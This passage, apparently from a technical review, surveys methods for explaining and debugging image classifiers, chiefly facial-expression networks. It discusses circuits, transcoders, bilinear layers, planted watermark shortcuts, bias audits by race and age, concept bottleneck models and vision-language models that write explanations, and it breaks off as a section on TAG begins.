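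The accuracy test uses only photographs of the circuit's own class. A happy circuit that raised d for every face would pass it, so the designers of the example network would have to test the circuit on sad faces too. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this problem by merging the circuits of two classes and showing that the merged circuit can tell the classes apart.

Repeating the search for the same class with different photographs gives different circuits. The overlap, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with an overlap of 0.6 share 150 edges. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy in the model and suggest that the search finds one of several plausible circuits. Part of the variation comes from the search itself, because an early choice between two similar edges affects every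 later choice. Larger samples of photographs gave more consistent circuits.

### Replacing blocks with sparse features

An edge between two blocks shows where information goes but not what the receiving block does with it. A transcoder is a network that imitates a block while using only a few features at a time. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, used a version that predicts each block's output from features in that layer and all earlier ones:

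ŷⱼ = z₁W₁→ⱼ + z₂W₂→ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼ→ⱼ

Here zᵢ is the list of features in layer i, and Wᵢ→ⱼ turns them into a contribution to the output of block j. Because the block's predicted output is the sum of these contributions, a researcher can see how much of it comes from each layer.

The researchers used three picture collections to train transcoders for two versions of CLIP, which differ in the size of the patches they cut each picture into. They then replaced the model's MLP blocks with the transcoders and kept all the attention heads. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for the version with larger patches when the transcoders use 128 features at each position. CLIP's answer comes from an extra position, here called the summary position, which gathers information from all the patches.

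| Pictures | Original model | Summary position only, all 12 layers | All positions, last 5 layers | All positions, all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 |

Replacing the blocks with transcoders only at the summary position doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but the original blocks still process all the patches. With every block replaced at every position, the model keeps between 83% and 91% of its accuracy. The transcoders capture about 90% of the variance in each block's output on average, and their errors accumulate from layer to layer. Even when accuracy is unchanged, the modified model may give different answers from the original on individual images.

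Chatzoudis and colleagues also tested the contributions to the last block. On ImageNet-100, keeping only the four largest of the twelve gave 80.56% accuracy, while removing just the largest gave 74.94%. They conclude that a few layers dominate the final result. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the same tests gave 59.96% and 59.68%.

This does not yet fully explain how the model reaches a label. The contribution scores apply to whole layers, not to named features, and the transcoders do not model the attention heads. A single picture also involves 76,800 active features, with 128 at each of 50 positions in each of 12 layers.

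### Digit classifiers read from their weights

Researchers have come closest to a full account with much smaller networks that they designed to be readable. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each of their hidden units multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs:

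a = (w · x)(v · x)

In the example network, a hidden unit is on for some photographs and off for others, so the formula for d changes from one photograph to the next. Without that switch, a single formula covers every picture. The score for a label is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, and a standard technique, eigendecomposition, rewrites it as a sum of squares:

score = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

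Each v is a pattern, or eigenvector, and its λ, or eigenvalue, gives the pattern's importance and sign. Suppose that L and R measure how far the left and right lip corners are raised, and the score is 2LR. Then

2LR = ½(L + R)² − ½(L − R)²

The first pattern, a smile on both sides, raises the score, and the second, a lopsided mouth, lowers it. With both corners at 1, the score is 2 − 0 = 2. With only one at 1, it is ½ − ½ = 0. The two patterns don't interact, so a person can examine them one at a time.

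For each digit, only a small fraction of the patterns had eigenvalues large enough to matter. The two most important positive patterns for the digit 5 detect its top stroke in different positions, and the next two detect its lower part. Keeping only a few patterns per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading patterns in separately trained networks had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

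These patterns can explain a single answer. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network still labelled it correctly, because the negative patterns lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. The positive patterns alone would not explain why the network chose 5.

The researchers also used the weights to predict mistakes. In a network trained without added noise, the patterns included stray pixels at the edge of the picture. Using only the weights, they built faint masks for these outer pixels. The masks made the network misread digits more often than scrambled versions did.

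The network most similar to the example has two labels, true and false. It was trained to label a picture true if it resembled one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that 1, with light and dark reversed. Pearce and colleagues analysed the true score minus the false score, which corresponds to d, and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its pattern was the target 1, and that pattern was sufficient for the task. The negative also counts as a match because of the squaring. According to Pearce and colleagues, earlier researchers had also worked out the rule in a conventional network, but they needed several methods, the original pictures and a hint about what to look for.

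The method works very well for networks this small. The full set of patterns is mathematically equivalent to the layer, and a few of them reproduce almost all of its accuracy. The method is therefore a partial exception to Lillicrap and Kording's remark that digit networks are hard to compress into a readable form. But people still have to interpret the patterns by eye, and Pearce and colleagues note that a pattern may mix several meanings.

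The networks are easier to analyse because they have a single bilinear layer and the pictures they label are small and centred. It also helped to train with noise, which made the patterns cleaner, and to penalise large weights, which removed many unimportant patterns. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports interesting structure in a two-layer network that recognises digits, but warns that the method works only for bilinear layers.

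The designers of the example network would therefore have to build a different network, without max pooling and with the on-off step replaced in its three filter layers and its hidden layer. Each bilinear layer doubles the number of pixel values the network can multiply together, so after four layers d would contain products of up to 16 pixel values. But splitting d into squares of simple patterns works only for products of two.

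### Circuits for facial expressions

A search of preprints for circuits in facial-expression classifiers found only general work on image networks. The closest study that *EXP-CAM* describes is by Rajaram and colleagues (2024), who extracted the parts of vision models responsible for recognising particular concepts and changed the models' predictions by editing those parts.

Researchers have found possible parts of a circuit for expressions. Khorrami and colleagues' AU12 filters could play the role of the lip-corner filters in the sketch. But nobody seems to have traced which second-layer filters feed them or how much of the happy score depends on them. Their network is small enough to patch every third-layer filter, which would take 256 extra runs for each pair of photographs.

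### When a circuit has thousands of connections

The example network has 348,824 connections, counting each link from one filter to another once, however many weights it has. A circuit that kept 1% of them would have about 3,500. If it gave the same label as the full network on 98% of new photographs of happy and sad faces, the designers could be fairly confident that most of the computation behind the labels runs through these connections. They could also use the circuit without understanding it, much as Żukowska and colleagues reduced OpenCLIP's errors without explaining what each edge carries.

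A list of 3,500 connections between numbered filters is far shorter than the log of every multiplication, but it also does little to explain why a photograph got the label happy. The number of connections also depends on what counts as one. In OpenCLIP, each edge in a transformer circuit carries 768 numbers for each of 50 positions, or 38,400 in all, so a circuit of 200 edges is larger than it looks.

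A long list is easier to understand if many of its entries do the same job. Image networks often learn rotated or mirrored copies of a feature, connected by matching weights. The example network's training code mirrors photographs at random, so a filter for the left lip corner probably has a counterpart for the right. If 900 of the 3,500 connections all helped combine edges into upturned curves, one sentence could describe them. If the remaining 2,600 could not be described this way, the designers would have to say so and report how much of d passed through them.

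The designers could also cut the circuit down to 20 connections that are easy to name. The explanation would then be readable, but the circuit might agree with the network on only 80% of photographs. Neither size is the correct one. A designer who publishes a circuit should report how often it agrees with the network at several sizes, so that readers can see what the simpler versions leave out.

Cammarata and colleagues' test would show whether the names explain anything. The designers would write a program by hand that finds edges, curves and lip corners as the sketch describes, without copying any trained weights. They would then compare its d with the network's on new photographs, looking most closely at the faces the network gets wrong. If the network is right about 95 faces out of 100 and the handwritten program is right about all 100, the two agree on 95. But the program would only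 show a way to recognise a smile, and would not explain any of the network's five mistakes.

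## Testing explanations against known answers

If designers explain the network with a handwritten program, they can check the program by comparing its answer for each photograph with the network's. A red patch over the mouth or a feature named "raised lip corners" doesn't predict the network's answers, and nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare it with. Designers can get around this by planting a reason in the training photographs, so they know in advance what a correct explanation should contain. They can also require an explanation to predict something measurable, such as the network's answer to the next photograph.

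Planting a shortcut works because networks readily learn them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list several that researchers discovered only after training. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, another wolves by the snow behind them, and a pneumonia detector relied on markers that differed between hospitals. The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender deliberately put a shortcut into face photographs.

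### A watermark tied to the smile

They took 1,000 CelebA photographs, half of them labelled smiling, and drew a watermark in the lower right corner of each. The watermark's opacity ranged from invisible to solid, and they counted it as bold above the halfway point and faint below it. They built two versions of the collection:

| Version | Not smiling, faint mark | Not smiling, bold mark | Smiling, faint mark | Smiling, bold mark |
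|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Asymmetric | 250 | 250 | 490 | 10 |

A bold mark nearly always means a smile in the symmetric version and no smile in the asymmetric version, where a faint mark is only weak evidence of a smile.

For each version, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 800 photographs and used the other 200 to decide which stage of training to keep. They then tested it on 19,400 new photographs, with 4,850 in each of the four groups, so that the mark no longer predicted the label.

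The symmetric classifier correctly labeled 94.0% of the 200 validation photographs, but only 51.3% of the balanced test set and 7.3% of its worst group. A classifier that used only the mark would get two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, averaging 50%. The asymmetric classifier correctly labeled 77.5% of its validation photographs, 59.4% of the balanced set and 1.0% of its worst group, so it too relied heavily on the mark.

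Without the balanced test, the researchers would have known only that the classifier could have used the watermark. Ordinary testing would not have shown that it did, because the validation photographs came from the same collection and the watermark predicted their labels too.

### Sorting the maps into groups

Delzer and Bender tested whether layer-wise relevance propagation, a kind of attribution map, could find the watermark. The program passes the score back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 3 and its two inputs added 4 and −1 to its sum, their shares are 4 and −1. The shares in every layer add up to the original score.

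These maps often gave the right answer for individual photographs. For some smiling faces, they showed the classifier relying on the bold mark and ignoring the shape of the mouth. For one unsmiling face with a bold mark, the mouth counted towards "not smiling" and the mark counted against it. But not every photograph contains the shortcut, so a designer might have to look through many maps to find out how common the problem is.

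Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the maps automatically. For each pair of maps, written as lists of numbers hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes a similarity

sᵢⱼ = exp(−|hᵢ − hⱼ|² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how close two maps must be to count as similar. The program links each map to its nearest neighbours and then places strongly linked maps close together on a plot. A cluster on the plot should contain photographs that the classifier labelled for the same reason, and a person looks at the cluster to work out what the reason was.

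In the symmetric version, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with bold marks, but only 6 had a bold mark. It put 12 smiling faces into the group with faint marks, and 7 had a faint mark. In total, it found 13 of the 20 photographs whose mark did not fit their label and wrongly flagged 29 others. In the asymmetric version, the researchers could not get usable groups.

They had expected SpRAy to do better because the paper that introduced it used a watermark as its example. They suggest that the method struggled because every photograph had a mark of some strength and the smallest groups were so small.

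Even these results probably overstate how well the method works. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers tried many settings and outlined the clusters by hand, knowing which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who did not know about the cue could do the same. Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the test with random weights, reported in 2022 that explanations may miss a spurious cue that the tester does not already suspect, as is the case when designers look for an unknown shortcut.

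SpRAy may also have found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Delzer and Bender trained another classifier to recognise blond hair, with gender as the planted cue, but SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour rather than gender. They counted this as a failure, though they suspect that background colour happened to predict the label in their small sample. They could not check because they had no labels for the backgrounds. Replacing the backgrounds and running the classifier again would show whether it was using them.

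### Removing the shortcut

An explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut should help designers remove it. Delzer and Bender applied five correction methods to the same trained classifiers. Four of the methods require specifying which photographs have a bold mark, using either the true labels or SpRAy's groups.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the output layer, on 32 photographs, eight from each group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains all the weights and emphasises the groups that have had the highest losses.

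Two methods from the ClArC family use a concept direction v for the bold watermark. P-ClArC replaces the activations a in one layer with

a − (v · a − v · z) v

where v has length 1 and z is the average for photographs without a bold mark. Every photograph then has the same amount of activation along v, so the later layers cannot use it. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the loss, λS², where S is the slope of the score along v. Training then makes the score less sensitive to the watermark.

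Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) needs no information about the marks. It uses the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) to make four counterfactual images from each photograph, and a teacher decides whether the expression really changed. If it did not, CFKD adds the image to the training set with the original photograph's label. For example, an unsmiling face with a darkened watermark is still labeled "not smiling". The method is meant for a human teacher, but in this study the teacher was a second classifier trained on photographs without the planted correlation.

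The table gives the average accuracy over the four test groups in percent, with the worst group in parentheses.

| Method | Symmetric, true mark labels | Symmetric, SpRAy's labels | Asymmetric, true mark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.3 (7.3) | 51.3 (7.3) | 59.4 (1.0) |
| DFR | 57.5 (34.1) | 54.0 (18.8) | 58.2 (1.5) |
| Group DRO | 56.3 (4.8) | 59.6 (40.8) | 64.0 (42.7) |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 (27.6) | 64.6 (34.6) | 65.6 (14.3) |
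| RR-ClArC | 68.7 (32.6) | 57.0 (12.6) | 80.5 (65.4) |
| CFKD | 79.6 (51.2) | 79.6 (51.2) | 86.6 (84.4) |

CFKD did best in every column, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher that had already learned to recognise smiles from unbiased photographs. Bender helped develop both CFKD and SCE, so the test is not fully independent.

The differences between the other methods are less reliable. The researchers trained only one classifier for each version and chose settings using validation sets whose smallest groups had two photographs each. Group DRO did better with SpRAy's faulty labels than with the true ones, which is most likely chance. RR-ClArC lost 11.7 points with SpRAy's labels. One of its 20 leading candidates would have done about as well as with the true labels, but the researchers had no reliable way to identify it.

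P-ClArC's gain of about 15 points in the symmetric version suggests that the concept direction captured some of the watermark's influence. But the researchers also retrained the layers after the correction, which may account for part of the gain. Scoring the classifier before retraining would show how much of the gain came from the direction alone.

### One map for thousands of faces

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *FaceX*, also plant cues, but their method averages attribution maps instead of sorting them. They illustrate the benefit with a gender classifier that relied on lipstick. The mouth stood out in only some of the Grad-CAM maps of six random photographs, so a designer who looked at only a few maps could easily have missed the pattern.

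FaceX divides each face into 19 regions, such as the hair, the nose, the upper lip and any earrings. For each region of each photograph, it computes

region score = (sum of the Grad-CAM values in the region) / (number of pixels in the region)

It then averages each region's score over all the photographs that contain the region and colours a standard drawing of a face by these averages. For each region, it also displays small squares cut from the photographs where the map was strongest. The drawing shows where on the face the classifier finds its evidence, and the squares are meant to show what that evidence is.

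Sarridis and colleagues tested FaceX on classifiers for gender and age, not expression. In each test, they made the label agree with another attribute, such as smiling or wearing a necklace, in 99% of the training photographs. They then checked how high the region containing that attribute ranked among the 19 regions. When the attribute was smiling, the mouth ranked first for both gender and age, and the strongest squares showed smiles. Over twelve tests, the matching region had an average rank of 2.25, compared with 10 for a random guess.

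With two planted cues, the higher-ranked region had an average rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67. The researchers explain that a classifier often needs only the easier cue, so the harder one may rank low because the classifier barely uses it.

A high rank is convincing only if the region ranked lower before the researchers planted the cue. The lips ranked first when the researchers planted lipstick, but also ranked first for a gender classifier trained on ordinary CelebA photographs. Both rankings could be correct, since lipstick is already correlated with gender in CelebA, but the planted test adds little evidence. The result for hair is stronger, because hair ranked 18th for the ordinary classifier and third when the researchers planted blond hair.

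A low rank is also hard to interpret. In the gender tests, eyeglasses ranked sixth when they were the planted cue. FaceX may have missed them, or the classifier may not have relied on them, which Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge can happen with a planted cue. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on men and women with and without eyeglasses would show whether it relied on them, as the balanced test did for the watermark.

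### Posed photographs and observed race

Real collections contain correlations that nobody planted, and audits are one way to look for them. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined 381 photographs from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, two collections that are supposed to show natural expressions. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

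A smile counted as posed if it had AU12 (raised lip corners) and parted lips but not AU6 (raised cheeks). For other expressions, the signs of posing were a recognisable actor, a plain background, or a face looking straight at the camera in bright artificial light. These signs are imperfect, since someone can smile sincerely in front of a plain wall. The percentages also do not describe the collections as a whole, because the samples had equal numbers of each label, while both collections contain mostly happy faces.

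The classifier could use a plain background as a shortcut if photographers chose one more often for happy faces than for sad ones. To check, designers would need to know what share of the photographs with each label were posed, and then change the backgrounds to see whether the classifier's answers change.

Khan and Stinson also ran two expression classifiers, one trained on each collection, on FairFace, a set of photographs that annotators had labelled by apparent race. They sampled 2,650 of the answers and checked which faces were smiling or neutral. The table covers faces the classifiers labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, and the study does not give separate figures for sad.

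| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Middle Eastern | not given | 51.4% |

For neutral faces, every group differed significantly from the White group. For smiling faces, the differences for the Latino and Middle Eastern groups were not significant.

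Khan and Stinson conclude that the classifiers were more likely to give a negative label to smiling people who were not White. The percentages do not quite show this, because they also depend on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a classifier gives a negative label to every frowning face and to 5% of smiling faces, whatever the person's race. In a group with 600 smiling faces and 100 frowning ones, 30 of the 130 negative labels go to smiling faces, or 23%. In a group with 900 smiling faces and 100 frowning ones, the share is 45 out of 145, or 31%. This gap is almost as large as the one between the White and Black groups, although the classifier treats the two example groups alike. A better measure would be the share of smiling faces in each group that got a negative label.

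Even a confirmed difference between groups would not show which cue caused it. The classifiers might respond to skin tone, to lighting, or to face shapes that were rare in their training photographs. Only 4% of the photographs that Khan and Stinson sampled from the two training collections showed people with the darkest skin tones. Changing only the lighting or only the skin tone in a photograph of a smiling face would help separate these causes.

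### Older faces

In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) measured errors by age, then tried to explain and correct them. They trained three types of network on 257,168 AffectNet photographs and tested them on posed photographs of children, adults and people aged 60 or over. The table gives F1 scores averaged over six labels, excluding surprise. The last column gives the scores after the researchers retrained the networks with more weight on rare combinations of age and expression.

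| Network | Children | Adults | 60 and over | 60 and over, after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The F1 score for happy varied by less than 0.1 between age groups. The score for sad dropped for older people, mainly because the networks labelled sad faces as disgusted. The largest drop was for neutral faces, which the networks often labelled sad or angry. Wang found the same error, but her photographs match the older adults' collection used here in number and age range. The two studies probably used photographs of the same people, so they are not independent evidence.

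Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and folds in older faces resemble the creases that younger people make when they express sadness, anger or disgust. Their attribution maps fit this idea, because the networks used much the same regions for neutral, sad and angry faces. But the maps also fit other explanations, such as one they cite from Grondhuis and colleagues, that older faces are harder to read because the facial muscles are weaker. A map highlighting the forehead cannot show whether the network responded to wrinkles or to how little the forehead moved.

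The reweighting gives better evidence about the cause. It changed how much each photograph counted in training but not the networks' design, so the improvement suggests that a shortage of older faces was part of the problem. For ConvNeXt, the gap between adults and older people shrank from 0.092 to 0.038, while the score for children fell slightly. The remaining gap may have other causes, including differences between the photographs, since all the older people came from one collection and the younger adults from five.

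The wrinkle hypothesis is easy to test in principle. Designers could use an image generator to deepen the folds beside the nose and mouth on a neutral young face while leaving the expression unchanged. If the sad score rose, the network would be responding to the folds. They could also smooth the skin of older faces to see whether the errors disappeared.

### Asking people to predict the answer

An accurate explanation of how a network works should help people predict its answers. To test this, researchers show two groups the same photographs and the network's answers, but give only one group explanations. Both groups then predict the network's answers to new photographs. If the group that saw explanations predicts better, the explanations taught them something about the network.

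The choice of new photographs greatly affects how useful a correct explanation appears. The symmetric version of the watermark classifier was right about 188 of the 200 validation photographs, and the reported group accuracies imply that it was wrong about all four whose mark did not fit their label. Someone predicting its answers by looking for a smile would have been right 188 times, compared with 192 for someone who knew the real rule and looked only at the mark. A study would need many participants to detect such a small difference. On the balanced test set, looking for a smile would predict the answer only 51.3% of the time, so knowing about the mark would be a clear advantage.

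The explanations must not reveal the network's answer. If participants see a map that highlights the evidence for "happy" beside a new photograph, they may guess that the network answered "happy". Researchers can reduce this risk by showing explanations only during the study phase, or by asking participants how the network would label the face if the person closed their lips.

Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *SketchXplain*, tested explanations of facial expressions on people, but they measured something different. They cite earlier research suggesting that attribution maps leave people unable to anticipate a model's behaviour, and they propose line drawings as a more intuitive alternative. Their program identifies action units in the photograph, locates them on the face and draws the lines that matter most. It then adjusts the lines to raise

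similarity(sketch, photograph) + λ · similarity(sketch, predicted label) − penalty for curvy lines

CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, measures both similarities.

In one user study, participants described how they interpreted the sketches. In another, participants had limited time to look at an explanation, recall the relevant facial movements and infer the classifier's label. Zhang and colleagues report that people interpreted the sketches more quickly than attribution maps and other kinds of line drawing.

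The timed study therefore measured speed, recall and recognition of a label, but did not test whether people could predict the classifier's answers to new photographs. The program also makes the label easier to recognise by adjusting each sketch to look like it. The results suggest that the sketches are easy to read, and so useful for communicating an answer, but they do not show that the sketches reveal why the classifier gave it. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a rationalisation and say that it does not trace the classifier's internal workings.

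A planted watermark would be a hard test for these sketches. During training, the program penalises maps that highlight pixels far from the relevant facial movement. This may teach the classifier to use the right part of the face, or it may only make the maps look better. Suppose the classifier still relied on the watermark and labelled an unsmiling face happy because the mark was bold. The program would make the drawing look happier, and participants would correctly infer the label "happy" without learning that the watermark had produced the classifier's answer.

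## Classifiers built to give their reasons

The program that draws a sketch can make a face look happier than it is because the sketch plays no part in producing the label. Designers can avoid this problem by building a concept bottleneck model, a network that first computes quantities people can name and then computes the label from those alone.

### Five named scores

A two-stage version of the happy-or-sad classifier could begin with five detectors, each trained on photographs in which human coders had marked one action unit (AU). A detector's score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (clearly present). The second stage multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to get d. The scores and weights below are invented, for a photograph of an elderly man who is smiling:

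| Action unit | Score | Weight | Contribution to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU6, raised cheeks | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| AU12, raised lip corners | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 |
| AU1, raised inner brows | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| AU4, lowered brows | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| AU15, lowered lip corners | 0.9 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Total (d) | | | −0.5 |

The classifier answers sad, mainly because of the AU15 score. This explanation is the second stage's actual calculation, so nobody has to test whether it is faithful to that stage. It also suggests where the mistake is, since lip corners are unlikely to be up and down at once. If the designers look at the photograph and find that the AU15 detector has mistaken a fold beside the man's mouth for a lowered lip corner, they can set that score to 0 by hand, which raises d to 2.2 and changes the answer to happy.

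They can also question the weights. *Interpretable Multimodal Classification with Linear Discriminant Tree Ensembles* (2026) has a table of facial movements that lists AU6 under both happiness and sadness. In the sum above, raised cheeks always count towards happy, even on a sobbing face. Adding the term −2 × AU6 × AU15 would fix this and still leave the formula short enough to fit on one line. Raised cheeks would then lower d whenever the lip corners are fully down.

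*When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) uses a second stage of this kind to grade pain in the faces of sheep. The weights in that stage show how much each named facial state adds to the score for each level of pain. An earlier design had added clinical descriptions to ordinary image features. Those features were already enough for the task, so training did not teach the model to use the descriptions. The descriptions became useful only after the ordinary features were removed.

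### Detectors that are deep networks too

The second stage explains why an AU15 score of 0.9 led to the answer "sad", but not why the detector gave that score. Each of the five detectors is a deep network that takes pixels as input, so the designers cannot fully explain its scores either. However, each detector has a narrower task than the original classifier, and the designers can check its results against human coding.

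Detectors for a facial movement also use evidence from elsewhere on the face. *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition* (2020) drew attribution maps for AU detectors and measured how much of the positive evidence lay inside a box around the relevant part of the face. For AU6 (raised cheeks), the share was between 42% and 50% on three datasets. The detectors may have also used the mouth, since raised cheeks and raised lip corners often occur together. However, attribution maps are imperfect, and a raised cheek may change the face outside its box.

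Hinduja, Canavan and Aathreya (2020), in *Impact of Action Unit Occurrence Patterns on Detection*, trained networks on which action units occur together to make detection more accurate. A detector trained this way might report raised cheeks partly because it has detected a smile. The second stage would then count the smile twice, once as a smile and once as raised cheeks.

The detectors for sadness may also be much worse than those for happiness. *Multi-View Dynamic Facial Action Unit Detection* (2017) reports F1 scores of 0.80 for AU6 and 0.83 for AU12, but only 0.31 for AU1, 0.17 for AU4 and 0.28 for AU15. These results are old, and part of the gap probably comes from how rarely some movements occurred. Accuracy for AU1 was 89.8%, which is easy to reach if most frames don't contain it. A readable weighted sum will still give poor answers about sad faces if three of its five inputs are unreliable.

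### Scores that carry more than their names

A detector's score can also contain information unrelated to the facial movement it is named after. Suppose the designers train both stages together to predict happy or sad, and most of the sad photographs have dark backgrounds. For faces with relaxed brows, the AU1 detector might learn to give 0.1 on a bright background and 0.4 on a dark one. A person would read both scores as "inner brows not raised" because they are below 0.5. But if training also changes the weight on AU1 to −5, the difference in background alone changes d by 1.5.

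Concept leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the label that the concepts themselves do not express. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. Training requires each score to predict its concept, but not to contain only information about that concept.

The best measurements come from bird classifiers. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify 200 species through 112 concepts such as "curved beak". Simple classifiers given only the human annotations for each photograph identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one annotator per photograph, so 37.5% is not a strict limit.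 But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the models' accuracy comes from something the annotators did not record.

Saralajew and colleagues tested a popular design that keeps a longer list of internal numbers for each concept besides its visible score. When they trained it on the annotations for individual photographs, it was right 67.5% of the time, but a simple classifier that received only the visible scores was right 52.2% of the time. In a version trained on one shared list of concepts per species, blurring the body part that a concept referred to lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of those cases, and someone reading the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

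Another design let each score depend only on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The accuracy obtainable from its scores was 43%, compared with 72% for a network that could use the whole picture. Even with small patches, when all birds of a species had the same concept labels, the network often used the bird's head to score concepts about its wings and tail, because the head identifies the species. Face detectors would have the same problem if designers reduced human coding by marking AU6 and AU12 as present in every photograph labelled happy. The detectors for AU6 and AU12 would then have the same training labels, and both could learn to detect happy faces.

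Leakage makes correction by hand less reliable. If the AU15 score partly measures the background, the second stage has learned to use that background information too. A person who sets the score to 0 after looking at the man's mouth also deletes that information.

Designers could look for leakage in a face classifier by fitting the weighted sum twice, once to human coders' AU marks and once to the detectors' scores. If the first version were right on 88% of new photographs and the second on 95%, some of the seven-point gap could come from leakage and some from legitimate detail, since a score of 0.6 can record a faint smile that a yes-or-no mark leaves out. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 wouldn't separate the two, because it would remove both the faint smiles and the background signal in the AU1 example. The designers would still have to change the background and see whether the scores changed.

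### The price of named concepts

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that designers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. The methods described so far give a good reason to agree. An attribution map or a short list of features is a simplified account of the classifier. Unless the classifier itself computes something simple, that account will be wrong for some photographs, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The weighted sum over five action units can't be wrong in this way because it is the calculation the classifier uses.

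The main reply is that the named concepts may leave out real evidence. Tears are a good sign of sadness, but no action unit covers them because they are not a muscle movement. *Concept frustration* (2026) states more generally that a bottleneck model may be less accurate than an unrestricted one when the task depends strongly on unnamed concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues, and Saralajew and colleagues agree, that some leakage can even be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete.

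The designers could add a detector for tears. They could also add one unnamed score and report its contribution to d for every photograph, so that readers can see how much remains unexplained. The sheep study shows the danger of adding an unnamed score. If that score alone is enough to label the faces, the named scores may contribute little to d after training.

How much accuracy a bottleneck costs in labelling expressions is unclear. A search of recent preprints found no study that compared an action-unit bottleneck with an ordinary classifier on the same expression photographs. The closest is Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, who compared two versions of a bottleneck for detecting pain. Pain is a useful test because the standard score is a formula:

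pain = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

The correct reasons are therefore known. The researchers used 48,398 video frames of 25 people and always tested the network on a person it had not seen. One version learned to predict pain from its AU scores. The other also had to change its prediction when the researchers set a relevant AU to zero inside the network, and keep the same prediction when they zeroed an irrelevant one.

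| Version | Agreement with the formula's AUs | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| With the extra requirement | 0.57 | 0.79 |

The first row shows a risk with bottlenecks in general. That network could use only its AU scores, yet most of the AUs it relied on were not the ones that define pain. The fall from 0.83 to 0.79 came from making it rely on the right ones, not from the bottleneck, which both versions had.

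### Models that write their reasons

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, take a picture and a question and write a reply, which can include a label and an explanation. Their designers don't have to choose concepts in advance, but the explanation can be well written and wrong. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) shows a face labelled sad that one model called neutral, with an orderly description of relaxed eyebrows and a closed mouth without a distinct curve. *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) tested 19 models that interpret emotions and found that unsupported claims were pervasive in current models and that larger models did not reliably solve the problem.

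In *TAG* (Thinking with Action Unit Grounding), Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to link a model's written reasons to specific regions of the face. TAG starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about seven billion weights. For each photograph, it describes the whole face, then discusses up to three regions, giving the coordinates of a box around each, and then writes one of seven labels. A reader can draw the boxes on the photograph and compare them with the text.

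TAG processes the whole photograph once and writes the box coordinates as part of its text output. Unlike in a bottleneck, the label can depend on pixels outside every box.

### How TAG learned to explain

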